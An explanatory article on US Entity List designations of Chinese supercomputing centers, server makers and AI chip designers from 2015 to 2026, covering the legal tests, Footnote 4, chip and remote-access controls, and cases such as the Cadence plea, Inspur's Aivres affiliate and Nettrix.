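# US Entity List designations of Chinese AI and supercomputing organizations

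## What an Entity List designation does

The Entity List is a US government register of foreign companies, universities, state bodies and individuals to whom suppliers may not send certain goods, software or technology without a license. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls on goods with civilian and military uses, keeps the register. It dates from February 1997, when its purpose was to address nuclear proliferation (Federal Register, 2025). In February 2015, BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centers that housed the university's machines. Over the next decade, BIS also added Chinese server makers, chip designers and AI developers.

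A listing restricts companies that supply the listed organization, sometimes including companies outside the United States. It does not freeze the organization's assets or forbid Americans to buy from it, as Treasury Department sanctions can. Many listed Chinese organizations have continued to acquire computing power through prohibited purchases, permitted purchases, rented machines, or a switch to Chinese-made chips. These routes are easy to confuse, and which one a case belongs to often depends on fine points of the regulations.

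### The legal test and the committee

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). To list an organization, BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the government to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the organization has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This wording comes from a rule that BIS (2008) issued to widen the grounds for listing.

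Reasonable cause is a much lower standard than proof in court. A significant risk is enough, so BIS can list an organization that has not yet done anything. The risk may also be outside the organization's control. For example, if a host government keeps preventing US officials from checking where exported goods ended up, BIS can list the company they wanted to visit. The regulation gives five examples of conduct that qualifies, including support for terrorism, certain dealings in conventional weapons, and obstruction of such a check. None of the five mentions supercomputers or AI, but the examples are not exhaustive, and the regulation's general wording can cover both.

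The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, decides who is added to or removed from the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all the members agree to wait. Adding an organization takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing the terms of its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single agency can block a removal. An agency that loses a vote can take the dispute to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the President.

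A company has no part in the committee's initial vote to list it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds names without prior notice or public comment. Its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that a warning would tempt the targets to speed up their purchases or set up new aliases and addresses. A listed company can ask to be removed, but it cannot appeal the committee's decision on that request within the agency. The published reasons for a listing are often only a sentence or two long, and the committee's reviews draw partly on classified material, so outsiders usually cannot check the accusation.

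### How to read an entry

The United States added Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models also known as Z.ai, to the Entity List on January 16, 2025. Its main entry, published that day in the Federal Register (2025), has the usual parts of a listing.

| Part of the entry | Zhipu's entry | Use to an exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Name and aliases | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd., also known as Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology Co., Ltd. | Identifies the legal person under restriction |
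| Address | An office building on Zhongguancun East Road, Beijing | Separates it from others of the same name |
| License requirement | All items subject to the EAR | Defines which goods need a license |
| License review policy | Presumption of denial | Indicates an application's chances |
| Footnote | None | Signals any extra rule for foreign-made goods |

In early 2025, a listing did not cover a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity, so the same rule listed nine more companies on the same grounds, six of them with Zhipu in their names. In 2015 the committee corrected a mistake by removing a German name, SATCO GmbH, from the list after an unrelated company of that name reported that the entry was hurting it.

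An "item subject to the EAR" is a good, program or technology that the regulations cover. That includes nearly everything in the United States or of US origin, and some things made abroad. The rules apply to an office printer shipped from Ohio as well as to an AI server. The supplier needs a license whenever the listed organization is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. License exceptions, which allow exports without an application, are almost never available, though the Bureau of Industry and Security makes a narrow allowance for civil aviation safety in India and Pakistan.

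The review policy affects an applicant's chance of getting a license. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to grant the license. Under case-by-case review, it starts without that presumption. The 2015 rule applied case-by-case review to the Chinese university and the three supercomputing centers, and a presumption of denial to seven parties in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Because BIS can still grant licenses, a listing is not quite an embargo. American hardware that arrives after a listing may have been licensed or already in transit. For example, BIS let shipments to Zhipu that were en route to port under actual orders on January 16, 2025 go ahead until February 18.

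### Foreign-made goods and Footnote 4

A license requirement for everything "subject to the EAR" leaves a large gap, because many parts in Chinese computers come from neither China nor the United States. For example, TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), has made chips for both American and Chinese designers.

Foreign direct product rules fill part of that gap. They extend US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology or software, and to goods from a foreign plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of US technology or software. The plant test is broader. Advanced foundries depend on American production tools, so a chip can fall under US export law even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

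A rule of this kind applies to an organization on the Entity List only if its entry carries a particular footnote. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced footnote 1 in 2020, aiming it at the telecommunications company Huawei. According to BIS guidance, the rule for that footnote applies to non-US companies. In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced footnote 4 and attached it to 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, including seven national supercomputing centers, the server maker Sugon, the processor designers Higon and Phytium, and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

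The Footnote 4 rule has two conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out in its general provisions on foreign-made goods. First, the item must be produced from US technology or software in listed categories of electronics, computing, telecommunications or information security, or by a plant that depends on them. Second, the supplier must have "knowledge" that a Footnote 4 organization is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something such an organization makes, buys or orders. The 28 entries still required a license for all items subject to the EAR, but the rule expanded the set of items subject to the EAR. BIS made the change because many supercomputer parts based on US technology are produced outside the United States, and conventional controls would have missed them.

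A Chinese company that designs a modest processor for office computers might order it from a foundry in Taiwan. If the company is on the Entity List without Footnote 4, it can usually keep ordering, because the chip is made in Taiwan and is too weak to fall under other US rules. With Footnote 4, the foundry needs a US license to deliver the chip, so a designer that owns no factory can lose its manufacturer in a day. The footnote matters less to a company like Zhipu, which mainly needs advanced AI chips designed by others, because separate rules cover those chips whoever the Chinese buyer is.

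### Country-wide chip controls and the Pentagon's list

That separate set also began with the October 2022 rule, which required a license to send any buyer in China high-performance chips, as defined by technical thresholds, or computers containing them. BIS said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial, and estimated that the new requirements would add 1,600 applications a year. A companion foreign direct product rule covered such chips made abroad. BIS also restricted supplies for any "supercomputer" in China, which it defined as a system of at least 100 petaflops at double precision (100 million billion calculations a second), or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

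A Chinese university needs a license for a top AI chip whether or not it is on the Entity List. A listing after October 2022 therefore adds little legal restriction on purchases of the most powerful hardware. It has more effect on products below the thresholds, such as older accelerators, ordinary processors, networking gear, and software. It is also a public warning to suppliers, though how far they heed it is an empirical question.

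The Defense Department keeps a separate list whose similar purpose can cause confusion. Under section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, it names "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Being listed can damage a company's reputation, and later legislation restricts Pentagon contracting with listed companies, but the listing does not create an export license requirement. A company can be on one list or both.

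### One server, four transactions

Take a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, well above the thresholds for China, and suppose the date is February 2025.

Suppose a US seller ships a server covered by the country-wide chip controls to a listed company in Beijing. The seller needs a license both because the buyer is listed and because of the chip controls, and BIS would judge the application under both review policies. If the machine were an ordinary file server, only the listing would require a license. The buyer's listing still triggers a license requirement in December 2026.

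**The buyer is the listed company's unlisted subsidiary, also in Beijing.** The Entity List did not automatically apply to this sale, because BIS then followed what it called a "legally distinct" standard, under which a listing covered a branch of the listed company but not a separately incorporated affiliate. The license requirement still applied if the seller knew that the parent would end up with the server, since the parent was then the end user. BIS could also notify a seller individually that a customer looked like a front. The chip controls required a license for this server anyway, but whether the plain file server needed one depended on whether the Entity List applied. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*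 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027, so the answer in December 2026 is the same as in February 2025.

When a listed company designed a chip and a Taiwanese foundry made it, the license requirement depended partly on whether the designer's entry carried Footnote 4. If it did, the foundry needed a license to deliver the chip, regardless of its performance, provided the plant that made it had the relevant US-derived equipment. Without the footnote, an AI chip above the performance thresholds came under the country-wide foreign direct product rule, while a weaker one generally did not. Foundries could not simply accept the designer's classification of a chip. Since January 2025, BIS has required them to presume that certain advanced logic chips are meant for data centers and need a license, unless specified evidence or an approved designer's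 status shows otherwise. The remote-access rule of November 2026 left designers in China fewer ways around that presumption.

**The listed company rents the server in Malaysia.** If the data center's owner had no Chinese parent, it could import the server without a license in February 2025, because the chip controls did not yet cover Malaysia. A Chinese-owned data center there would have needed a license, because since October 2023 the controls had applied to companies abroad with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rental, known as remote access, moved no hardware. The EAR define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport of goods as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. The usual reading was therefore that a listed company could rent the server, except for a forbidden use such as nuclear weapons work.

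That reading is open to challenge because the regulations also control an "in-country transfer", which includes a change in an item's end user within one foreign country. A tenant with a whole server to itself is arguably that server's end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not issue a rule on such rentals until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which made claims about the legality of earlier rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those claims contestable. The firm has the stronger argument on ordinary rentals, because BIS described its restrictions as new and gave data centers already serving Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a license.

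The 2026 rule depends on whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, so it treats a Chinese tenant the same whether or not the tenant is on the Entity List. A single server is far below the volume of computing at which the rental control begins. But the rule also requires a license to send such a server to Malaysia, unless it is going to a company with a US headquarters or parent.

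## Supercomputing centers and their processor makers, listed from 2015 to 2021

The first Chinese computing organizations on the Entity List built supercomputers, housed them or designed their chips. BIS listed 16 such organizations between February 2015 and April 2021: a military university, a military computing institute, a server maker, seven national supercomputing centers and six chip businesses.

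A supercomputer links thousands of processors so that they can work on one large calculation. The same machine can forecast the weather and model a warhead, so BIS's accusations concern users and uses more than the machines themselves. Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in petaflops, and its "peak" speed is the theoretical maximum. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest machines by the lower speed they reach on a standard test called Linpack.

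### The Tianhe machines and the Intel refusal

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, reports to China's Central Military Commission. It built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which were installed at national centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. In its February 2015 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that NUDT had produced the supercomputers with US-origin processors and boards, and that they "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities." The bureau did not say what calculations the machines had run or for whom, and it did not accuse the three centers of buying anything.

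The best-known restriction associated with this wave, on Intel's chip sales, began six months before the listing. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, ran on 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, which are add-on chips for heavy arithmetic. Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department had informed it in August 2014 that it needed a license to ship both kinds of chip for certain supercomputer projects with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel applied, and the department refused. The notice covered only Intel and particular projects, and the listing then extended the license requirement to every supplier. Intel didn't say when the department refused, so the refusal is weak evidence of how strictly BIS applied the case-by-case review it had promised for the four new entries.

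TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* reported that Tianhe-2's peak was planned to double to 110 petaflops in 2015, again with Intel parts. HotHardware's *US Government Rejects Intel's Attempt For Easy Xeon Processor Design Win* gave the machine's existing peak as 55 petaflops, while Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades* put its capacity at more than 33 petaflops, which matches its Linpack score.

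NUDT instead designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and replaced the Xeon Phis with it. The rebuilt machine, Tianhe-2A, entered the June 2018 TOP500 ranking with a peak of 100.7 petaflops and a Linpack score of 61.4 petaflops.

| | Peak (petaflops) | Linpack (petaflops) | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 54.9 | 33.9 | Intel Xeon Phi |
| Upgrade planned for 2015 | 110 | – | Intel Xeon Phi |
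| Tianhe-2A, 2018 | 100.7 | 61.4 | NUDT Matrix-2000 |

The refusal delayed the Guangzhou center's upgrade by about three years and left the machine slightly slower than planned. The center also switched only partly to Chinese chips, because each node of Tianhe-2A still had two Intel Xeons as its main processors. The rebuilt machine had 17,792 nodes, up from 16,000, so it needed some 3,600 more Xeons. These may have come from stock that predated the refusal, but the published specifications do not show whether they did.

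China's program to develop its own supercomputer chips was well under way before the first US listings. Chips from the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The center also supplied the processor for the Sunway TaihuLight at the Wuxi center, which took first place in the TOP500 in June 2016, only 16 months after the first listings. Its Linpack score was 93 petaflops, nearly three times that of Tianhe-2. A processor and a machine of that size take years to develop. The US refusal probably gave Chinese designers more money and a surer customer.

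### Sugon, Hygon and the AMD license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a broader reason for the second wave. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), effective June 24, named three organizations as the leaders of China's effort to develop exascale computers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second (1,000 petaflops). NUDT was already on the list, so BIS added the other two, the server maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology.

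BIS tied each organization to the military because exascale computing is not in itself a military activity, and the United States was building such machines too. BIS wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged various military users and uses of its computers. The Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff, with a mission to support military modernization. Outsiders could check this accusation more easily than the 2015 one, at least for Sugon, because it rested on the company's own statements.

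The other three entities were listed because of their ownership. Sugon was the majority owner of Higon, which held stakes in two chip companies in Chengdu. BIS found a "significant risk" that the three would become involved in misconduct, which is enough under the legal test, but did not accuse any of them of past misconduct. The entry for one of the Chengdu companies lists "Hygon" as an alias, the spelling the group uses when selling its processors.

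BIS did not mention the American company AMD, Intel's main rival in x86 processors (the type in most PCs and servers). In 2016 AMD had formed two joint ventures with Higon, then known as Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment. AMD owned most of one and a minority of the other, and it licensed its Zen processor design to them for $293 million plus royalties. Two ventures were necessary largely because AMD could more easily share its x86 rights, some of which it holds under an agreement with Intel, with a company it controlled. By 2018 Hygon was selling a server processor, the Dhyana, that closely resembled AMD's first Zen-based server chip. The 2019 rule put both ventures on the list.

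AMD had said shortly before the listing that the license covered a single generation of the design. After the listing, AMD could not send further technology or support without a US license, which BIS would review under a presumption of denial. The listing applied only to future supplies, so it did not cancel the intellectual property license or require Hygon to return the design it had received. Hygon has since developed later generations of x86 server processors from that design and, in 2022, sold shares on the Shanghai stock exchange. The listing came too late to stop the transfer that mattered most to Hygon, which the rules had allowed at the time. But Hygon lost access to AMD's newer designs, which improved substantially over the following years.

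In the same rule, BIS reported that NUDT had continued buying since 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, from four addresses missing from its entry. BIS added the name and addresses to the entry. The alias was easy to recognize in Chinese, where "guofang keji" means "defense technology," but a supplier who checked customers only against the English name could have missed it.

### Phytium and the exascale machines

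The third wave took effect on April 8, 2021. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered four more national centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers: Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai center that designed the TaihuLight processor. BIS accused all seven of acquiring US-origin items for activities that supported the Chinese military, its modernization "and/or" programs for weapons of mass destruction. That wording does not show which of the seven supported which activity. In October 2022, BIS wrote that the types of computing facilities at these organizations were used to design stealth technology, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, but it did not identify projects at individual centers.

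Phytium depended more on foreign suppliers than the other six did. It designs processors but has no factory, and it relied on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make them. Within days of the listing, media in Hong Kong and Taiwan reported that TSMC had suspended new orders from Phytium, and Alchip, a Taiwanese company that prepared Phytium's designs for manufacture, lost one of its largest customers.

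TSMC may have gone further than the law then required. Phytium's 2021 entry carried no footnote, so it generally did not cover chips made in Taiwan. The requirement became much clearer in October 2022, when BIS attached Footnote 4 to the entry. TSMC had many American customers and used American machines, so it had good reason to treat the listing as a warning before then. Phytium has continued to sell processors, though it is unclear who makes the newer ones.

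At least one of the exascale machines was apparently running by then. According to trade press reports in October 2021, two Chinese systems had exceeded an exaflop (1,000 petaflops) on Linpack. One was a new Sunway machine, which reportedly passed that mark in March 2021, a month before the third wave. The other was NUDT's Tianhe-3, reportedly built from Phytium processors and NUDT accelerators. The builders submitted neither result to the TOP500 at the time, so the reported speeds come from second-hand accounts.

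The evidence for the Sunway system is firmer. A Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the field's main award, for simulating a quantum circuit on it at 1.2 exaflops. That figure is for single-precision arithmetic, which is less demanding than the double precision used in the Linpack test, but only a very large machine could reach it. The third project, Sugon's, had depended most directly on an American design and was still unfinished, according to the 2021 reports. In December 2023 the Guangzhou center unveiled Tianhe Xingyi, a successor to Tianhe-2, and said that it used Chinese processors.

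BIS aimed to keep US parts out of these machines and largely succeeded with the main processors, but it did not prevent China from reaching exascale computing. A processor described as Chinese may be designed in Changsha or Tianjin with American software and manufactured in Taiwan.

### How the entries tightened

All 16 organizations were among the 28 that received Footnote 4 under the October 2022 rule. By then, BIS had also withdrawn the milder 2015 review policy for the Tianhe group, though it never drew attention to the change.

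| Listed | Organizations | Policy at listing | Presumption of denial from |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT | Case-by-case review | June 2019 |
| February 2015 | Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centers | Case-by-case review | October 2022 |
| June 2019 | Sugon, Higon, two Chengdu Haiguang companies, Wuxi Jiangnan Institute | Presumption of denial | Listing |
| April 2021 | Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou centers, Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics, Shanghai design center | Presumption of denial | Listing |

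In the 2019 rule, BIS explained only that it was adding a new alias and addresses to NUDT's entry. The harsher policy appears without comment in the table of entries at the end. The three centers' entries also changed without comment, almost certainly in October 2022, since that year's rule cites no amendment to them between 2015 and then.

### Cadence's sales to an NUDT alias

NUDT needed design tools for its own chips, and for more than five years after its listing it obtained some of them from Cadence Design Systems of San Jose, California. Cadence sells electronic design automation (EDA) products, the software and hardware engineers use to lay out a chip and test the design before a foundry makes it. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls.

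Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had dealt since 2002 with the customer Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which US authorities identified as an alias of NUDT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) reports 56 violations, worth $45.3 million, between September 2015 and September 2020. The bureau's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* divides that sum into about $22 million of hardware sales, $9.9 million of hardware and related software on loan, $10.8 million of ready-made chip designs and $2.6 million of software.

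The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* recounts that Cadence's export control officer warned staff by email on the day of the 2015 listing that sales to NUDT would need licenses. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive." The customer's address on file, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the NUDT campus. Technicians who serviced the equipment there described a military site without internet access. In August 2016, a Cadence vice president for the Asia-Pacific region wrote to another executive that CSCC was the "fabless maker for the China TianHe supercomputer." Cadence China went on to make more than $43 million in sales to CSCC.

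Cadence's American lawyers froze the account in September 2020, after a change to a separate rule on military users led the company to check its customers more thoroughly. BIS did not add CSCC to NUDT's entry as an alias until June 2022.

Most of these goods were in low control categories, and an ordinary Chinese chip company could generally have bought them without a license. NUDT's listing made the sales illegal. The case is good evidence that a listing can restrict more than the general rules do, but also that this one failed for years to stop a supplier whose local staff wanted the business.

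In October 2020, Cadence agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, which was not yet on the Entity List. The regulations also forbid anyone to deal in goods they know were exported illegally, and this rule applied even though Phytium was unlisted. Phytium received software and chip designs between November 2020 and February 2021. Cadence halted the process on March 31, eight days before BIS listed Phytium, and no hardware transfers were completed.

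The Justice Department counts at least 59 illegal exports, while BIS counts 56. BIS's full order has 61 charges, three of them over software downloads by other listed companies. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalty was $95 million. Because each agency credited payments to the other, the total was $140.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). That is about three times the value of the sales. Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) reported that the company could expect three years of probation. The plea agreement needed a federal judge's approval.

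A 2019 review by Cadence's China sales team mentions support for CSCC's "7nm project," a reference to an advanced manufacturing process. The order does not connect the sales to a particular finished processor, so this evidence does not show that Cadence's tools contributed to the Matrix-2000 or Tianhe-3. It does show that NUDT relied partly on prohibited American purchases to replace American chips with its own.

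### The Jinan tender

A much smaller case concerns the Jinan center, which BIS listed in 2021 with "Shandong Computing Center" as an alias. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) is based on a Chinese government procurement notice. According to the Mandarin version, *（独家）美国列管的“济南超算中心” 今年仍采购英伟达AI产品* (2026), the center announced on June 17, 2026, that a Tianjin company, Qiyuan Jiasu, had won a contract worth RMB 148,500 (about $20,000) to supply the center's "edge intelligent computing team" with AI workstations and graphics cards. The notice names two Nvidia products, the RTX 5090 graphics card and the DGX Spark desktop AI computer.

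Nvidia sells the DGX Spark in China through ordinary channels. The standard RTX 5090 needs a license for any Chinese buyer, but Nvidia also makes versions of the card for the Chinese market, and the notice does not specify which one the center ordered. Which version it is matters less when the buyer is listed. An analyst at a Taiwanese research institute told Radio Free Asia that a dealer who lawfully holds such goods in China still needs a US license to transfer them to a listed organization. Footnote 4 supports that reading because it can cover Nvidia products made in Asia. Unless Qiyuan Jiasu had a license, which is unlikely given the presumption of denial, delivery would probably have broken the rules.

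The website of the supplier, Qiyuan Jiasu, uses the same company description as that of Sitonholy, a former Nvidia partner that BIS listed in April 2024, and names the same customers in the same order. Both companies give the same districts for their production and marketing bases. A commentator on China's AI industry suggested to Radio Free Asia that Qiyuan Jiasu might be Sitonholy's new shell, though the outlet found no direct evidence that the same people control both.

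The notice records an award, which does not prove delivery, and gives the quantity only as "one lot." The price suggests a rough upper limit of ten standard RTX 5090 cards or five DGX Spark desktops, based on US launch prices of $1,999 and $3,999 each. That would be useful to a research team testing or adapting small AI models. But ten RTX 5090s have a combined peak of roughly 0.016 petaflops in double precision, the arithmetic used in most physical simulation, while the Tianhe-2A supercomputer's peak is about 6,000 times higher.

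## Server makers and AI chip designers, listed from 2023 to 2025

The organizations BIS listed up to 2021 mostly built or housed a small number of very large machines, or designed processors for them. From March 2023 it also listed companies that sell servers and AI chips to a wide market. Server makers need a steady supply of processors, which they can buy through many subsidiaries, while chip designers without factories cannot make their products unless a foundry does it for them. BIS attached Footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to many foreign-made goods, to all of these entries.

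| Effective date | Companies | Entries | BIS's grounds | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2023 | Inspur Group | 1 | Acquiring US items for military modernization | Presumption of denial |
| October 17, 2023 | Biren, Moore Threads and related companies | 13 | Developing advanced computing chips | Presumption of denial |
| January 16, 2025 | Sophgo and related companies | 16 | Developing such chips, supplying public security bodies, risk of passing goods to Huawei | Presumption of denial |
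| March 25, 2025 | Inspur subsidiaries | 6 | Contributing to Inspur's supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial |
| March 25, 2025 | Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI, Henan Dingxin | 4 | Exascale development, manufacturing for Sugon | Policy of denial |

### Inspur Group without its subsidiaries

Inspur, of Jinan, was the world's third-largest supplier of servers for cloud data centers when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed its parent company, Inspur Group, in March 2023. Inspur relied on American parts. Nvidia was its second-largest supplier in 2019, the last year for which it named its main suppliers, and received nearly 8 percent of its purchasing budget, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*. BIS (2023) wrote in its rule that the group had acquired and tried to acquire US-origin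 items in support of China's military modernization, but gave no example of a purchase. BIS listed 4Paradigm, an AI software company, and Loongson, a processor designer, on the same grounds and terms.

BIS named only the parent, but most of the servers came from its subsidiary Inspur Electronic Information Industry, a separate company traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange, with sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) describes the "legally distinct" standard as longstanding. On a plain reading of that standard, Nvidia and AMD could keep selling to the subsidiary.

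They hesitated because that freedom ended whenever the parent became involved in a deal. Footnote 4 applies if the listed company is a party to the transaction in any of several roles. Free Malaysia Today's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur* (2023) quoted a Commerce Department spokesperson who called shipments to related companies a "red flag" for diversion, in which exported goods go to an unauthorized user or use. A supplier that ignores a red flag will find it hard to claim later that it did not know. The parent and the subsidiary also shared a corporate address, though the subsidiary proposed to change its own within days of the listing.

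An export lawyer who works with chip companies said many of his clients had paused shipments. AMD was seeking clarification, and Nvidia's chief financial officer told investors that the company would "probably be working with other partners." The Commerce Department said it was reviewing Inspur's entry and would update it as appropriate. BIS did not name any of Inspur's subsidiaries until two years later.

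Little is known about what they bought in the meantime. In March 2025, Reuters could not immediately determine whether the American companies had kept supplying them (*US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*). Inspur Electronic Information Industry's revenue rose by about three-quarters in 2024, to roughly 115 billion yuan, so it must have had a source of processors. Many such purchases would have been lawful. The country-wide chip controls restricted the most powerful accelerators, but an unlisted Chinese company could still buy ordinary server processors and the slower AI chips that Nvidia designed for China, as long as Inspur Group was not a party.

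On March 25, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed six Inspur subsidiaries, including Inspur Electronic Information Industry and a company in Taiwan. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses them of contributing to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items for Chinese government or military projects. They were therefore listed for their own alleged conduct, not just for having a listed parent. Their entries carry a policy of denial, which is stricter than the presumption of denial on the parent's entry.

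Listing companies by name can take considerable work. The entry for Inspur's main subsidiary has eight aliases and 19 addresses. One location in Jinan appears as 1036 Inspur Road, 1036 Wave Road and 1036 Langchao Road, because Inspur's Chinese name, Langchao, means "wave."

### Aivres, the American affiliate

BIS did not include Inspur's California business in the 2023 listing. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) summarizes a 2026 New York Times investigation of that business. After the listing, the business changed its name to Aivres and kept the same offices and staff. From April 2024 to February 2026, it exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no company in China may receive without a license.

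Accounts conflict about what happened next. IANS reports that the goods were diverted to China. Asia Times, also drawing on the New York Times, reports that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, but they could have done so from Southeast Asia. It adds that the Wall Street Journal had found some Aivres servers diverted into China in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* apparently describes the same Journal investigation, but reports that a Shanghai startup used chips that an Indonesian company operated in Jakarta, an arrangement that lawyers considered legal.

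The Jakarta version is more specific. It also fits a plan reported in *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (The Manila Times, 2026) for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Aivres servers in Malaysia. Much of this trade therefore looks like rented computing, though some servers may have gone on to China.

Nvidia needed no export license to sell to Aivres inside the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export. Before the remote-access rule of November 2026, Aivres could generally ship to a data center in Indonesia or Malaysia that had no Chinese parent. These shipments would have broken the rules if Inspur Group had been a party to them, for instance as the real purchaser, or if anyone had sent the servers on to China without a license. The New York Times reported that federal officials have begun looking into the business, but the status of the inquiry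 is unclear.

Inspur's stake in Aivres is also uncertain. Inspur Electronic Information Industry's interim report in August 2023 called Aivres a wholly owned unit. The annual report published in April 2024 no longer mentioned Aivres. By November 2025, the Wall Street Journal was putting Inspur's stake at 33 percent.

### Nettrix and the Suma companies

Four more companies in the March 2025 rule had ties to Sugon, the server maker that BIS listed in 2019. BIS accused them of involvement in developing exascale supercomputers and of providing Sugon with "significant manufacturing capabilities."

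Nettrix started in December 2019, six months after Sugon was added to the Entity List. According to Asia Times, it began with Qin Xiaoning, a Sugon vice president who left and took about 200 employees with her. By December 2022, Nettrix had partnerships with more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel, Nvidia, Broadcom and VMware. In 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers with graphics processors, after Inspur and H3C. In March 2024 it opened a laboratory with 128 AI servers, most of which used Intel processors and Nvidia chips.

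Swanson and Fu, in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, described the founding of Nettrix as a way around US restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips*, Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft could still deal with Nettrix without breaking American law because BIS had not listed it. The country-wide controls still applied to the most powerful chips.

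The New York Times reported that Nettrix had supplied servers with Intel and Nvidia chips to Chinese organizations under US sanctions, and cited procurement documents showing that Nettrix and Sugon shared several customers. If a customer was on the Entity List and the hardware was subject to the EAR, Nettrix needed a license to transfer it, even inside China. Nettrix replied that its sales had broken no rules and that it had not helped Sugon bypass sanctions. Sugon told investors that it did business with Nettrix but owned no shares in it.

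In July 2019, a month after Sugon was added to the Entity List, it sold a 30 percent stake in a Suma company to a firm whose legal representative was Nie Hua, a former Sugon senior vice president. Two years later, a marketing brochure for an Intel-powered Sugon server mentioned both Suma and Nettrix. BIS took no action then and listed Nettrix more than five years after the company was founded.

### The Affiliates Rule

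By 2025, BIS was adding affiliates to the list "one by one," according to Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025). The Affiliates Rule, effective September 29, 2025, replaced this practice with automatic coverage of any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. Indirect stakes counted and stakes were added together, so a joint venture would be covered if two listed companies owned 30 and 25 percent of it.

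The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the rule a marked improvement on the earlier standard in its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. Under that standard, a listed company could register a new subsidiary quickly, while BIS had to discover it, put it to a committee vote and publish an entry. This gap could encourage schemes to divert goods through affiliates. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) gives that danger as the bureau's reason for acting.

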